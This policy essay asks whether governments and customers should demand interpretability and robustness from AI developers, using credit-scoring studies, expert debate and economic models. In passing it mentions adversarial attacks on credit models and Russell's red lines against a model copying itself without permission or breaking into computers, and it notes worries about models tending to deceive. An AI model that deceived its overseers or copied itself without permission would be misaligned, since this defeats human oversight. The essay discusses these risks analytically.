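# Should governments and customers demand interpretability and robustness from AI companies?

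## What is being demanded, and why the market may not supply it

Many AI systems lack interpretability and robustness. A system is interpretable to the degree that people can understand how it produces its outputs. It is robust to the degree that it keeps working as intended when inputs are unusual, conditions change or someone attacks it. Many current systems are neural networks, which learn their internal settings from data, and even the companies that build them cannot fully explain the results. One question is whether governments should let companies sell or deploy AI only if they make progress on both properties. Another is whether customers (the consumers, businesses and public bodies that buy AI) can push companies to make the same progress.

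Bank lending is a useful first example because banks both use AI and buy it. About 86% of UK financial firms have adopted AI, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, up from 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* describes adoption moving into credit risk assessment. Outside companies supply much of this AI, including about half of the systems that matter most, according to Wraight (2026) in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. So the bank is often only the deployer (the firm that uses the system in its own business), and another company, the provider, developed it.

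### One refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses a loan because its model predicts that the applicant will not repay, and the applicant asks why. Explainability is the ability to give a person understandable reasons for a particular output such as this one. It is easy to do with a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for income, length of employment and so on. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes a method that US regulators suggest, which is to name the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants. A neural network has no separate points for each factor, because the effect of income may depend on everything else in the application. The bank then needs a post-hoc explanation, a simplified account that a separate method produces after the model is built. These explanations can be inaccurate,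 and O'Shaughnessy adds that they can give a false impression that a system is robust or free of bias.

The bank's risk manager wants to know how the model works overall, which is the question of interpretability. A thousand explanations of individual refusals might not show this, since the next applicant may be unlike all the previous ones. One option is an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. For large neural networks, the hope is mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to identify the internal parts and steps by which a network computes its outputs. Interpretability also matters to supervisors. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, points out that underpriced risk or unlawful discrimination can go unnoticed inside a model that nobody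 understands.

Rule-makers have to deal with inconsistent definitions of "interpretability" and "explainability". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a distinction close to the one above, in which interpretability concerns a model's inner workings and explainability concerns the reasons for an output. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) treats the two words as synonyms and distinguishes instead between "local" explanations of one decision and "global" explanations of the whole algorithm. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US standards agency, explainability concerns "how" a system reached a decision and interpretability "why", which is nearly the reverse of the first distinction. A law that demanded "interpretability" without defining it might produce either a letter to the applicant or an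 audit of the entire model.

Robustness, meaning here whether the model will still work in a recession, is separate from either. In *Why Do Models that Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) fitted default models to US mortgages from each year between 2004 and 2016, then used each model to predict defaults in the other years. The model built on 2006 loans predicted 37% too few defaults among 2007 house-purchase mortgages and over 52% too few among refinancings. Even when given the true later path of house prices, interest rates and unemployment, which no lender could have had, it predicted 12% and 32% too few, respectively. These models were logistic regressions, which are about as interpretable as credit models get, so a model that people can read in full may still fail when the economy changes. Random forests, a more complex machine learning method, typically did worse. Models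 can also err in the other direction. *COVID-19 Broke My Credit Loss Model* (deRitis, 2020) reported that the 2020 spike in unemployment led models to predict a wave of defaults that, at least in the first months, did not come.

Forged applications test adversarial robustness, which is robustness against people who choose inputs to make the system fail. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) used records from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender, and altered only entries that an applicant could plausibly misstate, such as income, debts and the purpose of the loan. On unaltered data, a logistic regression and a transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) each caught about 76% of the loans that went bad. Under the most damaging attack, the logistic regression caught 56% and the transformer 51%. That attack exploited the model's internal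 mathematics, which an ordinary applicant could not access, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

### Progress or a fixed standard

Governments and customers can demand that a company meet a fixed standard or that it make progress. A fixed standard consists of a test and a pass mark. For example, a government could ban the sale of any credit model that catches less than 70% of bad loans under a listed set of attacks. A demand for progress could require the company to spend a certain share of its budget on the problem, publish its results, or do better than last year.

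Some of these forms of progress are easier to check than others. Spending is easy to verify but may not improve anything. Publication requires an agreed test, though no pass mark. Yearly improvement requires a test and a baseline, and it is hardest for companies that did the work early and have less left to gain. A fixed standard gives buyers something definite, but somebody has to choose it, and NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. Lenders have already faced this difficulty. According to *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring* (2025), most organisations either dropped the data from 2020 and 2021 or left it unadjusted, and examiners disagreed on whether to require one of these approaches or let model builders decide.

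A provider tested against only one attack may also end up defending against only that attack. Niewzwaag and colleagues trained a neural network on examples of one attack, and the share of bad loans it caught under that attack rose from 70% to 85%. Against a different attack, the same network caught 63%, while a network with no defensive training caught 75%. Part of the drop came from the trained network being more lenient in general, since it also caught fewer bad loans when applications were honest. A provider could have reported real progress on the first test while its product got worse on the second. Training on a mixture of attacks gave more even results, which suggests that a sensible standard would need to use several attacks, perhaps including some that the provider has not seen.

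*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) distinguishes legal mandates, which prescribe conduct, from evaluation obligations, which require a firm to identify and document risks but let it decide what to do about them. Evaluation obligations are closer to a demand for progress, though a firm could evaluate faithfully every year without improving anything.

### The levers, from weakest to strongest

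| Lever | What it means for the company | Who can pull it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | It must publish or report facts, such as test results, without having to reach a set standard | Legislatures and regulators |
| Liability after harm | It must compensate people whom its system has injured | Legislatures and courts make the rule; injured people bring the claims |
| Purchasing requirement | It loses a particular buyer unless it meets that buyer's terms | Governments and large firms, through contracts; consumers mostly by declining to buy |
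| Market-access condition | It may not sell or deploy the product at all until it meets the requirement | Legislatures, and regulators to which they give the power |

The order is only rough. A purchasing requirement from a national government, or from all the large banks at once, can be almost as strong as a condition of market access, while a liability rule that caps damages at a trivial sum may do less than an embarrassing disclosure. Governments and customers can use each lever to make either kind of demand. For example, a government department could buy only from providers that publish yearly robustness results, or only from those that pass a set test.

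The levers also differ in timing. Gillis and colleagues observe that a lending algorithm, unlike a loan officer's judgement, is a mathematical object that a regulator can test before any applicant depends on it. That is an argument for acting before deployment. Another is that penalties after the event depend partly on luck, because a careful lender may suffer heavy defaults in a recession. But inspecting a complex model in advance can cost a regulator far more than counting bad outcomes later. One compromise is to set a rule for the model itself but check compliance only when something has gone wrong.

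### Hidden quality

If banks wanted robust models and would pay extra for them, providers would have enough reason to build them without further pressure. The case for demanding interpretability or robustness rests on the claim that this does not happen. Economists offer two reasons why it might not.

One reason is hidden quality, where the seller knows more about a product than the buyer can check. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic treatment, a "lemon" being a bad used car. In Akerlof's example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should sell. But buyers cannot see quality. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less to them will sell, so the cars on offer have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to a buyer, which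 is less than the price. The same happens at any other price *p*, because the cars on offer have an average quality of *p*/2 and are worth only three quarters of *p* to a buyer, so nobody trades. Akerlof chose cars for clarity rather than realism. In less extreme cases the market survives, with fewer sales and lower average quality.

The quality of credit models can be hard to see in the same way. The three models that Niewzwaag and colleagues tested scored almost the same, between 0.903 and 0.906, on a standard measure of how well a model separates good loans from bad, where 1 is perfect. But under the worst attack on each, the neural network caught 70% of bad loans and the transformer 51%. A bank that compared them only on past loans would have had no reason to pay more for the more robust one. Banks also don't always know what they have bought. The 2024 British survey covered 118 firms,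 according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, and 46% reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used. techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* reports that the problem seemed worst among firms that relied on outside suppliers.

The analogy with used cars is imperfect, however, because Akerlof's sellers know which cars are bad, whereas an AI provider may know little more than its customers. Akerlof notes that trade continues when both sides share the same estimates of quality, so his argument gives no reason to expect the AI market to collapse, and it has not. The analogy supports only a weaker claim about incentives, that if buyers judge every seller by the group's average, most of the reward for one seller's improvement goes to the group.

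Markets do develop remedies, and Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand lets disappointed customers avoid that seller next time. But brands ought to work best for faults that show up quickly, and a credit model's weakness in a recession may go unnoticed for years. Explanations are easier to sell in one respect, since a bank can see whether each decision comes with reasons. Beaudouin and colleagues report that customers increasingly treat explainability as a quality feature. It is much harder to see whether those reasons accurately describe how the model reached its decision.

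### Harm that falls on others

The other market failure is an externality, a cost that falls on people who are neither the buyer nor the seller. It would remain even if buyers could check everything. Suppose a provider of credit models could spend 10 million pounds on a robustness programme that prevents 30 million of expected harm (each possible loss multiplied by its probability, then added up). Only 6 million of that harm would fall on the provider, in repairs and lost business. The programme would leave society as a whole 20 million better off, but the provider would lose 4 million by running it and so would decline.

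Suppose also that 3 million of the remaining 24 million in harm would fall on the banks that buy the model, and 21 million on others, such as applicants whom the model wrongly refuses or taxpayers who rescue a failed lender. Fully informed banks would pay up to 3 million extra for the safer model. With the provider's own 6 million, that makes 9 million, which is still less than the programme costs. If the banks cannot verify the work, they will not pay even the 3 million. Customer pressure would succeed here only if the banks' own share of the harm exceeded 4 million and they could check what they were paying for.

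How much of the harm falls on the customer depends on the kind of failure. A bank that lends to forgers loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to press its supplier about forgery. A wrongful refusal mainly harms the applicant, who did not choose the model. Customers are therefore likely to push harder for robustness against fraud than for honest explanations to the people they turn away.

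Disclosure could lead the provider to count the banks' 3 million, but by itself it would not make the provider count the other 21 million. If liability made the provider pay for all the harm, the provider would spend 10 million to save 30 million. Partial compensation could also be enough. If victims recovered a share *s* of the 24 million, the programme would save the provider 6 + 24*s* million, which exceeds the 10 million cost once *s* passes one sixth. Weak explainability makes even that share harder to recover, because an applicant who cannot find out why the model refused the loan will struggle to prove a claim. Bankruptcy limits liability further. Suppose the 30 million represents a 1% chance of a 3 billion disaster, and the provider is worth 800 million. The provider cannot lose more than it has, so its expected loss is at most 8 million, and it would again decline to spend 10 million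 on the programme.

A mandate avoids both difficulties by requiring the programme regardless of who could sue or collect. The provider ends up 4 million worse off, unless it can raise its prices, and everyone else gains 24 million. But the regulator has to estimate the costs and benefits correctly. If the programme would prevent only 8 million of harm, the mandate wastes 2 million. A provider facing full liability would have its own reasons to avoid that mistake. The 10 million must also include the value of any accuracy, speed or computing power given up for interpretability or robustness. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that overly strict explainability rules could impede useful innovation, and would let banks use some complex models with adequate safeguards. Beaudouin and colleagues likewise consider explanations socially useful only when total benefits exceed total costs.

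This arithmetic assumes its numbers are known, but for real AI systems most of them are disputed. Can a regulator or buyer specify the demand precisely enough that a company can't meet its wording without serving its purpose? Can companies meet it with the methods they have? If they do, does that reduce harm? For example, does the refused applicant get the true reason, and does the model stay accurate in the next recession? How much does compliance cost, how much does it reduce performance, and how long does it delay products? Do buyers choose the better system once they can identify it?

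## What experts, companies and critics argue

Few people in this debate deny that AI systems are opaque or that they can fail badly. The disagreement is about what to do. Some want the law to require models that people can understand, while others would test what a model does without examining its inner workings. Still others would rather fund research than require anything.

### Interpretable models by default

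Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposed the most specific rule in *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a 2023 statement to the US Senate. Rudin would ban black boxes (models whose calculations people cannot follow) from decisions that deeply affect someone's life, unless nobody can build an equally accurate interpretable model for the task. The ban would cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. It would also exempt models that are 100% accurate and those whose results a person can easily check.

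Rudin's argument concerns high-stakes decisions, which usually rely on tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, to predict outcomes such as whether a borrower will default. Rudin claims that for these problems a model small enough for an index card can be as accurate as a large neural network, so a bank could use one without losing accuracy. In Rudin's view, explaining an opaque model after the fact is no substitute, because such explanations often misdescribe the model. A readable model also keeps the professional responsible for the decision. Rudin's laboratory helped develop a score called 2HELPS2B, which estimates a critically ill patient's risk of seizure. Neurologists give points for what they see in the brain measurements, and a table converts the total into a probability. A neurologist who distrusts one of the readings can see how many points it added.

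If Rudin is right about accuracy, a black box is hard to defend for these decisions. But the rule depends on that premise, and Rudin accepts that language generation and speech recognition benefit from very complex models, so the rule would not cover chatbots.

The exception for accuracy also needs to specify how hard a bank must look for a simpler model and how close in accuracy that model must be to count as equal. If one half-hearted attempt is enough, any bank can avoid the rule. Requiring proof that no such model could exist would make the exception unusable, because a failed search proves very little. A regulator could settle both points by publishing its own interpretable model for each task and allowing a black box only if it is more accurate by a stated margin.

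A readable model can still be a bad one, like the default models that failed in 2007, so Rudin also wants high-stakes algorithms to be tested carefully and the results made public. One such algorithm was software that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse mixtures of DNA. A federal judge ordered the office to disclose the source code, concerns about accuracy came to light, and the software eventually went out of use. The judge later cited estimates that the software had a more than 50% chance of reaching a wrong conclusion when a sample contained DNA from four or more people.

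### Judging systems by what they do

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, rejected explanation mandates in a 2018 interview with *Wired*, calling the idea "a complete disaster". Hinton argued that people cannot explain most of what they do, and that an employer who has to explain a hiring decision will make up a story. He said a neural network that recognises pedestrians may have learned a billion numbers, and that if a few simple rules could do the job, programmers would have written them long ago. He wanted regulators to judge systems on performance instead, by running experiments to test whether a system is biased or whether a self-driving car kills fewer people than a human driver.

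Hinton and Rudin disagree less than they seem to. Complex models help most with tasks like recognizing pedestrians in images, while Rudin's rule is mainly about tabular data. Her rule also allows a black box when a readable model is less accurate. Their remaining disagreement is partly factual, about how often a readable model is as accurate as a black box.

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar case about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers still do not fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Doctors use both drugs because they have evidence that they work. London adds that medical theories are often wrong, so a plausible mechanism can give doctors false confidence in a treatment that does no good. Suppose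 a black box finds 95 cancers in every 100 and a readable model finds 90. Choosing the readable model means missing five more cancers in every 100. London argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something in return.

Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard counter in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that patients benefit only if doctors interpret a system's output correctly and act on it. In the cancer example, suppose doctors act on 80% of the black box's correct findings, because they can't tell which to believe, and on 95% of the readable model's. The black box then leads to treatment for 76 patients and the readable model for about 86. Real doctors might behave differently, and they might also act on a readable model's mistakes. Hatherley and colleagues add that clinicians may simply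 prefer systems they understand, which gives designers a reason to build them even without a mandate.

London's comparison with drugs is also imperfect because aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, while a model's accuracy depends on how closely the new patients resemble the old ones and on whether they receive the same care. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes an attempt in the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A rule-based model learned that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the records because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to send home could have killed people, even though it fitted the records well. The researchers caught the error because they could read the rule, and they decided against a more accurate neural network that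 might have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

Defenders of performance testing can answer that a proper trial would have exposed the problem. It probably would have, but only if the trial had let the model send asthmatic patients home.

### Is there a double standard?

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues make a more careful version of Hinton's point about hiring in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They argue that critics often hold algorithms to a standard that no human decision-maker meets. A loan officer gives a reason, such as low income, and isn't asked to show how their brain reached the decision. Even the stated reason may be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost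 four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave position as a reason.

Zerilli and colleagues still think an algorithm should offer the sort of reasons we expect from people. A refused loan applicant, for example, would be told the main factors behind the refusal rather than how the network works internally. The double-standard argument therefore counts much more against requiring interpretability than against requiring explainability.

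In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that algorithms should sometimes be held to a higher standard than people. One possible justification is scale. A prejudiced loan officer harms that officer's applicants, but if forty banks buy the same model, an applicant it wrongly rejects may be rejected by all forty. However, a tester can run a model on ten thousand pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, which is impossible with a loan officer. Detecting that kind of discrimination may therefore require less explanation of a model's decisions than of a person's.

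### Accountability without mandated explanations

If stated reasons are unreliable, the law could focus on results. Joshua New and Daniel Castro proposed this in *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability* (2018), for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation of technology. They would require whoever deploys a system to show that the system works as intended and that they can find and correct harmful outcomes. Explanations would be one of several ways to do this. Regulators would reserve the heaviest penalties for careless firms that cause serious harm. New and Castro object to mandatory explanations partly because they could push firms towards less accurate models, and partly because they would impose a requirement on algorithmic decisions that many human decisions do not face.

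Holding businesses responsible for the errors of the AI models they use could lead them to put pressure on providers. A bank, for example, would have a reason to demand test results before buying a model. But somebody has to notice the harm, and a wrongly refused loan applicant looks just like a rightly refused one, because without the loan neither can show that they would have repaid it.

### Proof of safety before release

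Holding companies accountable for outcomes also comes too late when nobody can repair the damage. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, would require developers to prove before release that a system will not cross certain red lines, such as copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. Russell, who also argued for red lines before the US Senate in 2023, points out that makers of aircraft and medicines have to satisfy a regulator first. One objection is that nobody knows how to prove such things about a large neural network, so the requirement would amount to a ban. Russell answers that this is the developer's problem, just as a drug company must run its trials even if it finds them difficult.

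People who want guarantees about a model's behaviour also want to see inside it, partly because testing can miss rare failures. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts to trigger a forbidden behaviour and none succeeds. The tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.3%, since the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. For a service that handles 100 million requests a day, a 0.3% rate would mean 300,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the tests, and attackers will look for ones that do not.

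In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued that developers should show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, a lower standard than proof. They also called on large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and listed interpretability and robustness among the problems to work on. Russell and Hinton were among the paper's 25 authors. Hinton's participation need not be a reversal, because someone can oppose forcing firms to explain their systems and still want more research on how those systems work.

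A company that spends 9 billion dollars on AI research would have to put 3 billion toward the budget target, and it could reach much of that by relabelling work it already does to stop its chatbot giving wrong answers. A limit on risk is harder to evade this way, but somebody has to decide what level of risk is acceptable and whether the evidence shows that the risk is below it.

### Amodei's changing view

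*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful systems work. Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reliably reveal problems such as a tendency to deceive. But he thought interpretability methods were still so undeveloped that it was unclear what a law should require companies to do. He wanted governments to require disclosure instead, including of how companies use interpretability to test models before release, so that companies could learn from one another and outsiders could see which of them behaved more responsibly.

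The scan might not be ready in time. Amodei expected it to work within five to ten years (by 2030 to 2035), but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had a more ambitious target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. If it missed that target, a government that waited for the method to mature would act only after the systems it worried about were in use. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two through export controls on chips.

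Disclosure also gives officials no power to act on what they learn. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes this objection to SB 53, California's transparency law for the most advanced ("frontier") AI. It argues that the federal government would need legal authority to respond if disclosures revealed an imminent catastrophe.

By June 2026 Amodei wanted the government to have the authority to block AI models that posed unacceptable risks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that disclosure had been the right policy while the form of the risks was unclear, but that the risks had now arrived. The main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how seriously AI could threaten computer security. Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that qualified third parties test the largest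 ones for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. None of the proposal's five elements mentions interpretability.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, came a little closer in November, writing that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". The essay then sets out five principles for legislation:

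- risk assessments by the company
- outside testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, meaning independent inspectors with roughly the access of an employee
- a limit on using new models to build their successors
- control of the industry's overall pace

Stanton's (2026) summary of the five principles, in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, includes no requirement to understand a model's internals. The principles could still involve interpretability indirectly, since an embedded evaluator might ask to see what a company's own interpretability researchers had found.

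Within 19 months, Amodei moved from supporting disclosure to supporting conditions on market access. Those conditions depend on what testers and inspectors find, which avoids the problem of 2025, when nobody could base a law on interpretability scans because they did not work yet. A government can base a law on a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. This approach is fairly close to Hinton's advice to regulate performance.

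Some critics want stronger measures. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the first three principles but would pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland also thinks the government should be able to block releases, but expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so poor. The alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

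Amodei gives customers a smaller role. The November essay describes a "race to the top", in which companies copy a rival's good practices because those practices attract recruits and sometimes customers. He considers this effect strong but not sufficient, because a single company that defects could endanger the public.

### Regulatory capture

Anthropic has a commercial interest in interpretability, which Amodei stated openly in a 2025 essay. He wrote that the company would try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage", especially in industries that especially value explanations for decisions. He also noted that legal requirements for explanations already keep opaque models out of some mortgage assessments. A mandate for interpretability might therefore have helped Anthropic, yet Amodei argued against one. The later proposals for testing are more open to suspicion of self-interest.

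*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. This usually works through fixed costs, which weigh more on smaller companies. If testing costs every developer $20 million a year, it takes 4% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million and 0.04% from one that earns $50 billion. The larger company might welcome a testing rule because it hurts challengers more.

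According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's June proposal would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Start-ups would be exempt, but a challenger would face the full cost of compliance once it met these thresholds.

State law provides better evidence for the charge. In October 2026 a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked to the press. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft left out some of what the company would ultimately like to see in law (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).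 In November Amodei wrote that federal law should be mainly a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. In a similar criticism of OpenAI, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the company's proposed framework specified the override of state law far more fully than how to measure risks or who would assess them.

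People who distrust the companies draw opposite conclusions. Sacks would rely on product liability rather than an approval regime, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and his view is supported by the fact that a bankrupt company cannot pay full damages. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, favours regulation but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. Evaluators invited in by a company have no such penalties behind them.

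Other parts of the industry oppose mandatory audits, which suggests that audits don't simply benefit established companies. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a bill with licensed outside auditors and penalties of $1 million per violation. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits could put trade secrets at risk. Self-interest is a good reason to check who sets the thresholds, licenses the auditors and collects the fines, but it does not show that testing is a bad idea.

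### Paying for research instead

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness under DARPA, the US military's research agency, and events at which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses. It does not require companies to adopt the results before they can sell AI, and it calls for removing regulation that slows AI down.

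The economic argument for subsidizing this research is that companies tend to do too little of it, because developing and publishing a better method also helps their competitors. A mandate doesn't supply the missing knowledge, and if no method works yet, requiring companies to use one may produce only paperwork.

But better methods reduce harm only if companies adopt them. In the earlier credit example, a robustness programme would have cost the provider 10 million pounds and saved it 6 million, so it declined. If public research cut the cost to 5 million, the provider would run the programme voluntarily, but at 7 million it would still decline and the 30 million of expected harm would remain. Subsidised research can replace a mandate only when it brings the cost below the share of the harm that the company itself bears.

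Many supporters of mandates also want public money. Bengio and colleagues addressed their target of one third to both companies and public funders. Rudin wants the government to pay for more testing. NIST already tests face-recognition algorithms that anyone may submit, and Rudin would extend the programme to other high-stakes algorithms and to medical ones, such as those that detect irregular heartbeats from smartwatch data. The tests would be voluntary, but they would let a hospital or a bank compare products that it could not assess alone. Buyers could then ask other providers why they had not submitted theirs.

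## Economic models of mandates, audits and safety investment

People arguing about mandates often take for granted how companies will respond. A company might comply in full, do the minimum, hide more from inspectors, leave the work to somebody else or quit the market. Economists and computer scientists study these responses with game-theoretic models, in which each player does what is best for itself given what the others will do. These models cannot predict the effect of a real law, but they can show how a sensible-looking demand might go wrong.

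### How full explanation can drive firms out

Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, modelled two competing firms, such as lenders, whose AI makes decisions about customers. A regulator moves first and sets an explanation level *e*, from 0 (no explanation) to 1 (full explanation), to maximise welfare, which here means the firms' profits plus the customers' benefits. The firms then choose the quality of their products, and after that their prices. Finally, each customer buys from the firm that offers the larger benefit:

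benefit = *θq* − *p* − *t*(1 − *e*)*d*

Here *q* is the product's quality, *θ* is how much this customer cares about quality, and *p* is the price. The distance *d* measures how far the firm's style of explanation is from the one that suits the customer. For example, one lender might list the factors that lowered an applicant's score, while another says what the applicant would have to change to get the loan. *t* is how much a poor fit bothers people. A higher *e* shrinks the whole final term, because a fuller explanation is more likely to contain what each customer wants.

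That helps customers, but it removes a reason to prefer one firm over the other. Suppose the two firms explain in different ways, *t* is 1, and quality *q* costs a firm *q*². In equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing only its own choice, each firm charges 1 − *e* and serves half the market. At an explanation level of 0.5, the price is 0.50 and each firm takes in 0.25, which covers the 0.007 it spends on quality. At 0.99, the price falls to 0.01 and each firm takes in 0.005, so both lose money and leave.

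Customers gain what the firms lose from the lower price, so society does not lose. In this example welfare rises until *e* reaches about 0.986. At that point the firms can no longer cover their costs, and customers lose the product altogether. A mandate for full explanation can therefore leave everyone worse off. The result is weaker when both firms explain in the same way, because the model then has no equilibrium above a certain level. Mohammadi and colleagues also count this against full explanation, but without an equilibrium the model gives no prediction, so it isn't evidence of harm.

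Most of the paper's results are less alarming than its title. Mohammadi and colleagues found that mandates gave welfare at least as high as an optional scheme, in which the regulator sets the level of explanation and each firm decides whether to offer it. Full explanation causes no problems when customers care little about explanations or when quality is cheap to produce. In the example above, unregulated firms would choose a level of about 0.97, holding back the last 3% even though it costs them nothing to provide.

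Mohammadi and colleagues assume that explanations are free and do not reduce accuracy. They also leave out attackers who exploit explanations, applicants who use them to game the AI model, and rivals who use them to copy it. Adding any of these would weaken the case for full explanation. But their economic model also omits most of the reasons for wanting explanations. Its customers can already see quality, so they don't need explanations to judge it, and nobody uses an explanation to contest a wrongful refusal or prove discrimination. The warning about price competition matters most where firms have few other ways to differ, and real lenders also differ in brand, branches and loan terms.

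### Banning complex models or auditing them

Rudin's proposal to ban black boxes from high-stakes decisions raises the separate question of what a regulator should do when it cannot fully understand a lender's model. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares two policies. The regulator can restrict the lender to a short formula that anyone can read, or it can allow any model and control only a simplified description of it.

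The lender wants accurate predictions, while the regulator may also want a smaller gap between ethnic groups, or predictions that hold up in a recession. The regulator moves first. If it allows complex models, it chooses a few variables, say five, and sets the weights that a linear regression of the model's scores on those variables must show. The lender then builds the most accurate model that meets this requirement, so the regulator controls only the part of the model that the regression captures, and the lender chooses the rest for accuracy.

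Each policy therefore has its own cost. Under a ban, the regulator loses whatever five variables cannot capture about its own ideal model. Under an audit, it loses whatever the description misses about its disagreement with the lender. Let *L* be the score the lender would like to give each applicant and *R* the score the regulator would prefer. The regulator should allow complex models when

unexplained part of (*L* − *R*) < unexplained part of *R*

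where the unexplained part is the average squared error that remains after the best approximation with the chosen variables. Suppose this error is 0.020 for *R* and 0.005 for the disagreement. A ban then costs the regulator 0.020 and an audit only 0.005, so the ban is inefficient. If the disagreement were so large and complicated that 0.030 of it stayed unexplained, the ban would be better.

The variables an explanation covers also matter. Many explanation tools summarise a model's average behaviour, which Blattner and colleagues show is generally the wrong target. In one example, a lender's model uses past defaults and whether the applicant has a home-equity credit line (a loan secured on a house). The credit line signals lower risk in normal times but higher risk in a recession. If past defaults account for more of the variation in scores, a general summary will cover them and omit the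 credit line, even though lender and regulator already agree about past defaults. An audit aimed at recession risk would report the weight on the credit line.

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 American credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They predicted defaults over the next two years and held back a fifth of the files to check the results. The complex model used 518 variables and boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. The simple model was a linear regression on five variables. With both models, the lender approved anyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85%. The researchers inferred ethnicity from names and addresses.

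| Lender's model | Approval gap between majority and minority applicants (percentage points) | Mean squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, five variables | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, audit of average behaviour | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, audit aimed at group differences | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

Both audited models were fairer and more accurate than the simple one, and this remained true when Blattner and colleagues allowed ten or twenty variables instead of five.

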